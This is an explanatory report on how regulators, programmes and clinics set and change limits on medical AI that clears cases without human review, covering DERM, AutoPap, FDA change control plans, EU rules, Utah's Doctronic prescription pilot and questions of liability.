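NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises a new site to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but it sets no numerical threshold for the move. Skin Analytics takes this to mean confidence in taking good photographs and excluding unsuitable lesions. A clinic could have that confidence without knowing how many cancers DERM misses there.

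In 2022 Skin Analytics said it calculated DERM's sensitivity from the cases in which a dermatologist overturned a discharge. Without a second reader there are no such cases, and the clinic has to rely on checking a sample of discharges and on patients who come back.

NHS England's 2024 report outlines a replacement for the full second read. Dermatologists would review a sample of 660 lesions that DERM had classified as benign, perhaps every three months. If the results were poor, the clinic could sample more often or bring back the full second read. The sample is large enough to detect a fall in negative predictive value from 99.8% to 99%, which is a rise from 2 to 10 melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions, but too small to detect a rise from 2 to 4.

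The report simulates three failures of DERM, in which the share of cleared lesions that are not melanomas falls to 98%, 97% or 96%. Only 2.5% of all the lesions were melanomas, so clearing lesions at random would give 97.5%, and DERM does worse than chance in the 97% and 96% simulations. Quarterly sampling took an average of 109 days to detect the fall to 98%.

Follow-up in skin services is less dependable than in Scottish eye screening, because nobody photographs discharged patients again unless they ask. One NHS provider planned to text them after six months to ask whether they had any concerns. This would catch some worrying changes, but a patient who has just had an all-clear may not recognise a slow-growing cancer.

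Skin Analytics lists 25 NHS partners but does not say how many have dropped the second read. DERM has had a European Class III certificate, for the highest-risk devices, since February 2025, and the company describes it as the first legally approved autonomous system for detecting skin cancer. *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (HospiMedica, June 2026) reported a Class III certificate for DERM Zero, which works on a standard smartphone and could be used in pharmacies, where the hospital results may not apply.

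### The dermatologists' objections

The British Association of Dermatologists objected to DERM's use in December 2022. In its letter, as quoted by Skin Analytics, the association argued that studies had overestimated such software, which might miss rare cancers because it could not recognise more than 2,000 skin diseases. It also argued that a consultant still had to confirm benign results, and that software had no legal authority to sort urgent patients on its own.

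Skin Analytics replied that it knew of no legal obstacle and that DERM only has to separate cancers from benign lesions. This is a fair answer for most patients on an urgent cancer pathway, but not all. Thomas and colleagues report that DERM called three of 19 rare cancers benign, although two of the three lay under the skin and should not have been in the service. Experts told NICE that a patient without cancer may still have a painful skin disease. A dermatologist could diagnose it at the first appointment, but a patient discharged by DERM may move to a slower queue.

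By July 2025 the association was arguing about more than whether software should have this role. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), it called for stronger regulation, better data and more training as the technology approached mainstream use.

### Darker skin

DERM has assessed very few cancers on black or brown skin. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, it assessed 159 lesions on patients in the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale based on how skin reacts to the sun. Of the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, only one was an invasive skin cancer. DERM caught it, but one case is too few to estimate its sensitivity in these patients.

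NICE reports that the more recent data from DERM's maker also include no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but considers the numbers too small. By the rule of three, DERM would have to assess 30 cancers in this group without a miss to show that it catches at least 90%. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so collecting 30 would take at least 6,000 skin cancers overall, or about 100,000 urgent referrals. DERM also excludes the palms, the soles and the skin under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

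Until there is more evidence, the second reader remains the safeguard for these patients. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send them to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects 2–4% of patients. This works only if staff record the skin type, and in Birmingham they had not done so for 63% of the lesions in the first version's data or 35% in the second's.

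## Who sets the limit, and who can raise or withdraw it?

In the United States, only the FDA can raise a limit it has written into a machine's approval, and the manufacturer must apply first. Laboratories, hospitals and screening programmes can always be stricter. Where the regulator has set no limit, as with ChestLink in Europe, the hospital and the manufacturer decide how many cases the machine clears.

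### Four places to write a limit

| Where the limit is written | Example | Who can change it | How fast, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's approved use | The AutoPap clears up to 25% of slides | The FDA, if the manufacturer applies | Approval for primary screening took 23 months and a trial of 25,124 slides |
| A condition of an approval or recommendation | A health professional reviews DERM's patients with black or brown skin | The body that set it, here NICE | NICE allowed three years for gathering evidence |
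| A national programme's protocol | In England, a person gave every slide cleared by FocalPoint a rapid review | The programme | England issued strict calibration rules about three years after the faults in Wales |
| A clinic's or laboratory's own policy | A dermatologist checks every patient DERM would discharge | The clinic | At once, with no set amount of evidence |

A local policy is the quickest way to tighten a limit, because a laboratory director can have people read every case the machine clears starting the next day. It also does the least to stop anyone from loosening one. A clinic that drops its second reader saves money and stops seeing most of the machine's misses. The FDA is slow, but unlike the manufacturer and the laboratory, it earns nothing from a higher limit.

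### Raising an American limit

The AutoPap has a premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding kind. To raise its cap, BD would have to submit a supplement to that approval, almost certainly with new clinical data.

Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers agree some changes to a device with the FDA in advance. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. If a change passes, the manufacturer can introduce it without asking again; otherwise, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device as it was. A company that departs from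 its plan risks seizure of the product or an injunction.

Predetermined change control plans are optional, officials explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). FDA records show none for the AutoPap. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. The agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group, a newsletter publisher.

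Such a plan probably could not raise a cap like the AutoPap's. Every change it covers must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications for use, which describe what the device does and for which patients. The AutoPap's indications include its 25% cap. The FDA considers most changes to indications too difficult to judge in advance, though it may accept minor ones, such as use with an additional compatible component. None of the FDA's examples involves a cap on unread cases, so this conclusion is an inference from the general rule.

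However, a plan could raise the sort rate of a device that has no cap, such as IDx-DR, or one that clears fewer cases than its cap allows. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and needs no new submission as long as the monitor's sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original. Software that clears cases would clear more of them if it gave fewer false alarms.

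Suppose software screens 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease, and the plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to three percentage points. Retraining lowers it by two points.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 88% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 5,400 of 9,000 | 6,750 of 9,000 |
| Diseased patients cleared | 100 | 120 |
| Sort rate | 55% | 69% |
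| Miss rate among cleared cases | 18 per 1,000 | 17 per 1,000 |

The software now misses a fifth more diseased patients, although its miss rate among cleared cases has fallen slightly. A plan that lets software clear cases should therefore limit the number of diseased patients cleared as well as the miss rate.

Under the guidance, the FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that a series of small declines in performance can't add up unnoticed. It also suggests they consider whether the reference standard tends to make the same errors as the device, which was the weakness in the AutoPap trial, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

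A manufacturer could also ask the FDA to approve two steps from the start. The machine might clear 25% of cases at first, then 35% once a sample of a stated size had shown a low enough miss rate among the cases it would newly clear. This would turn NeoPath's 1998 plan into one the FDA could enforce. Whether the FDA would accept this is uncertain. The agency encourages companies to discuss changes to indications with its reviewers before applying.

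### The FDA's view of images nobody reads

The FDA has allowed autonomy in the AutoPap and IDx-DR, but it has been more cautious in radiology. When it eased the rules for software that points out suspicious areas on images, it excluded software meant to replace a radiologist's review, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. To sell software like ChestLink in the United States, a company would therefore need to make a separate case for it.

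Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that two American radiology societies asked the FDA to wait before developing a route to approval for autonomous software, including software that identifies normal examinations. Their main complaint was that nobody had established how to show that such software works equally well at different hospitals.

In its most recent relevant decision, on 1 April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale. Harrison.ai had sought the exemption in October 2025, and most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA pointed to change control plans as a way to achieve some of what the company wanted. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the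 agency was concerned about the limits of monitoring devices after sale.

The petition concerned software that assists radiologists, so the refusal doesn't settle whether software may clear films alone. The petitioner argued that radiologists readily notice when assistive software gets worse. The FDA replied that a radiologist often cannot know whether the software is right about a particular patient, because in breast screening, for example, that may take a biopsy. This objection applies even more strongly to software that clears films alone, because radiologists never see those films.

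### Certificates and human oversight in Europe

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer states what its device is for, and an organisation called a notified body checks the evidence and issues a certificate. National governments authorise notified bodies, and no central EU agency approves devices. Vara obtained its certificate for clearing mammograms through this process.

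The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. It must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or its conditions of use, so the manufacturer needs its agreement to remove a cap from the stated purpose. If the stated purpose contains no cap, a hospital may be able to clear more cases without a new decision by the notified body.

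Manufacturers must also collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents to national authorities. This works well when a device fails visibly, but a cancer that appears two years after software cleared the mammogram looks like any other interval cancer, and no one can report it until someone connects it with the software.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need a notified body's certificate. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, but does not generally require a person to review each result. Software that clears cases without individual review could therefore comply if trained staff monitored it and could switch it off.

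These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has written its limits into a contract. Its agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, sets three phases:

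| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The stricter terms described earlier, which require 250 checked renewals in each class of drug, are the widely reported version and also appear in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. The agreement's list of permitted medicines has at least nine classes, so those terms would require at least 2,250 checked renewals before the AI could act alone. Under the signed terms, the first 250 patients might include only about 28 per class. By the rule of three, 28 error-free renewals would rule out only an error rate above about 11%, and one of the classes is blood thinners. The state can amend the terms in writing, so the reported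 version may reflect a later change.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no thresholds for passing. The measures include how often physicians agree with the AI, how quickly patients get renewals and how satisfied patients are. None counts patients harmed, although Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each new phase, but sets no threshold for that either.

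That response followed a letter of 20 April in which the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board has only an advisory role, so it could not force a suspension.

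Officials continued to consider new conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examined whether the AI should have access to patients' existing health records.

After five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, the AI acting alone would have renewed a prescription when a physician wanted more information. At that rate, the monthly sample in phase three would include only three to six of those 65. Many of these renewals may have been harmless. In the pilot's first reports, Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor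 to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Unlike the AutoPap's terms, Utah's plan has physicians go on checking a sample of the machine's own decisions.

The pilot also depends on the FDA's restraint. Utah can suspend only its own laws, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal ones. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI had joined the experiment, and two large health systems had signed on.

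### Liability for a case nobody read

Missing abnormalities on Pap smears was already expensive for American laboratories when the AutoPap arrived. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* reports that smears and similar samples accounted for a third of malpractice cases in anatomic pathology in 1994 but 77% of the money paid out. In 1995 the average payment was $116,560.

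Claims usually began when a woman developed cancer and somebody looked again at her old slides. Federal rules require the laboratory to re-examine a patient's smears from the previous five years when she has a high-grade lesion or cancer. The rule presumably covers slides a machine has cleared, in which case a person would first read such a slide after the diagnosis, knowing that the woman was ill. Experts looking for mistakes may call too many slides abnormal, as in the Polish audit, so a jury could easily get an exaggerated idea of what the machine should have detected.

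When a person misreads a slide, a court can ask whether that person was careless, but when a machine clears a slide without human review, the question is whether the laboratory was entitled to leave it unread. Neil Rosen, a lawyer interviewed by Relias Media, said that a provider which adopts automated screening takes on a duty to use it correctly. He was speaking mainly of Papnet, but his point also applies to slides cleared without human review. A laboratory would have a good defence if it stayed within the cap, calibrated the machine and excluded high-risk slides, and a poor defence if it exceeded the cap.

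The manufacturer may be hard to sue in the United States. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against makers of devices with premarket approval if the makers followed the FDA's requirements. If the AutoPap cleared a slide from a woman with cancer, she might therefore have no claim against either the manufacturer or a laboratory that followed the rules. By contrast, a new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without negligence. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

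Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic. It also protects physicians from professional discipline when they are merely named as the prescriber and rely on the AI. This avoids blaming someone who never saw the case, but it doesn't establish what standard of care the AI must meet. According to TechTarget, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries.

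### Taking permission away

No regulator appears to have lowered the limit or withdrawn permission for AutoPap, IDx-DR, ChestLink, DERM or Vara's software. When FocalPoint cleared slides with high-grade abnormalities in Wales, BD changed the calibration but left the 25% limit in place.

This record is only weak evidence that the machines are safe, because a regulator needs evidence of harm before it acts, and clearing cases without checking them produces very little of that evidence.

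The FDA can withdraw a device's approval after offering the company a hearing, and can suspend it sooner if the device is likely to cause serious harm. Utah can end its agreement at any time and for any reason.

Having enough people to take over the work may be harder. If a laboratory has let a machine clear a quarter of its slides and must suddenly read them all, it has a third more first readings to do. In the earlier example of a breast screening clinic using Vara's software, the number of readings would more than quadruple. Vara's monitoring system can trigger a return to full reading, but a clinic that no longer employs enough radiologists could not manage it without delaying women's results. A low cap keeps a return to full reading feasible, and a programme that raises its cap should first establish who would read the cases if it had to reverse the decision.
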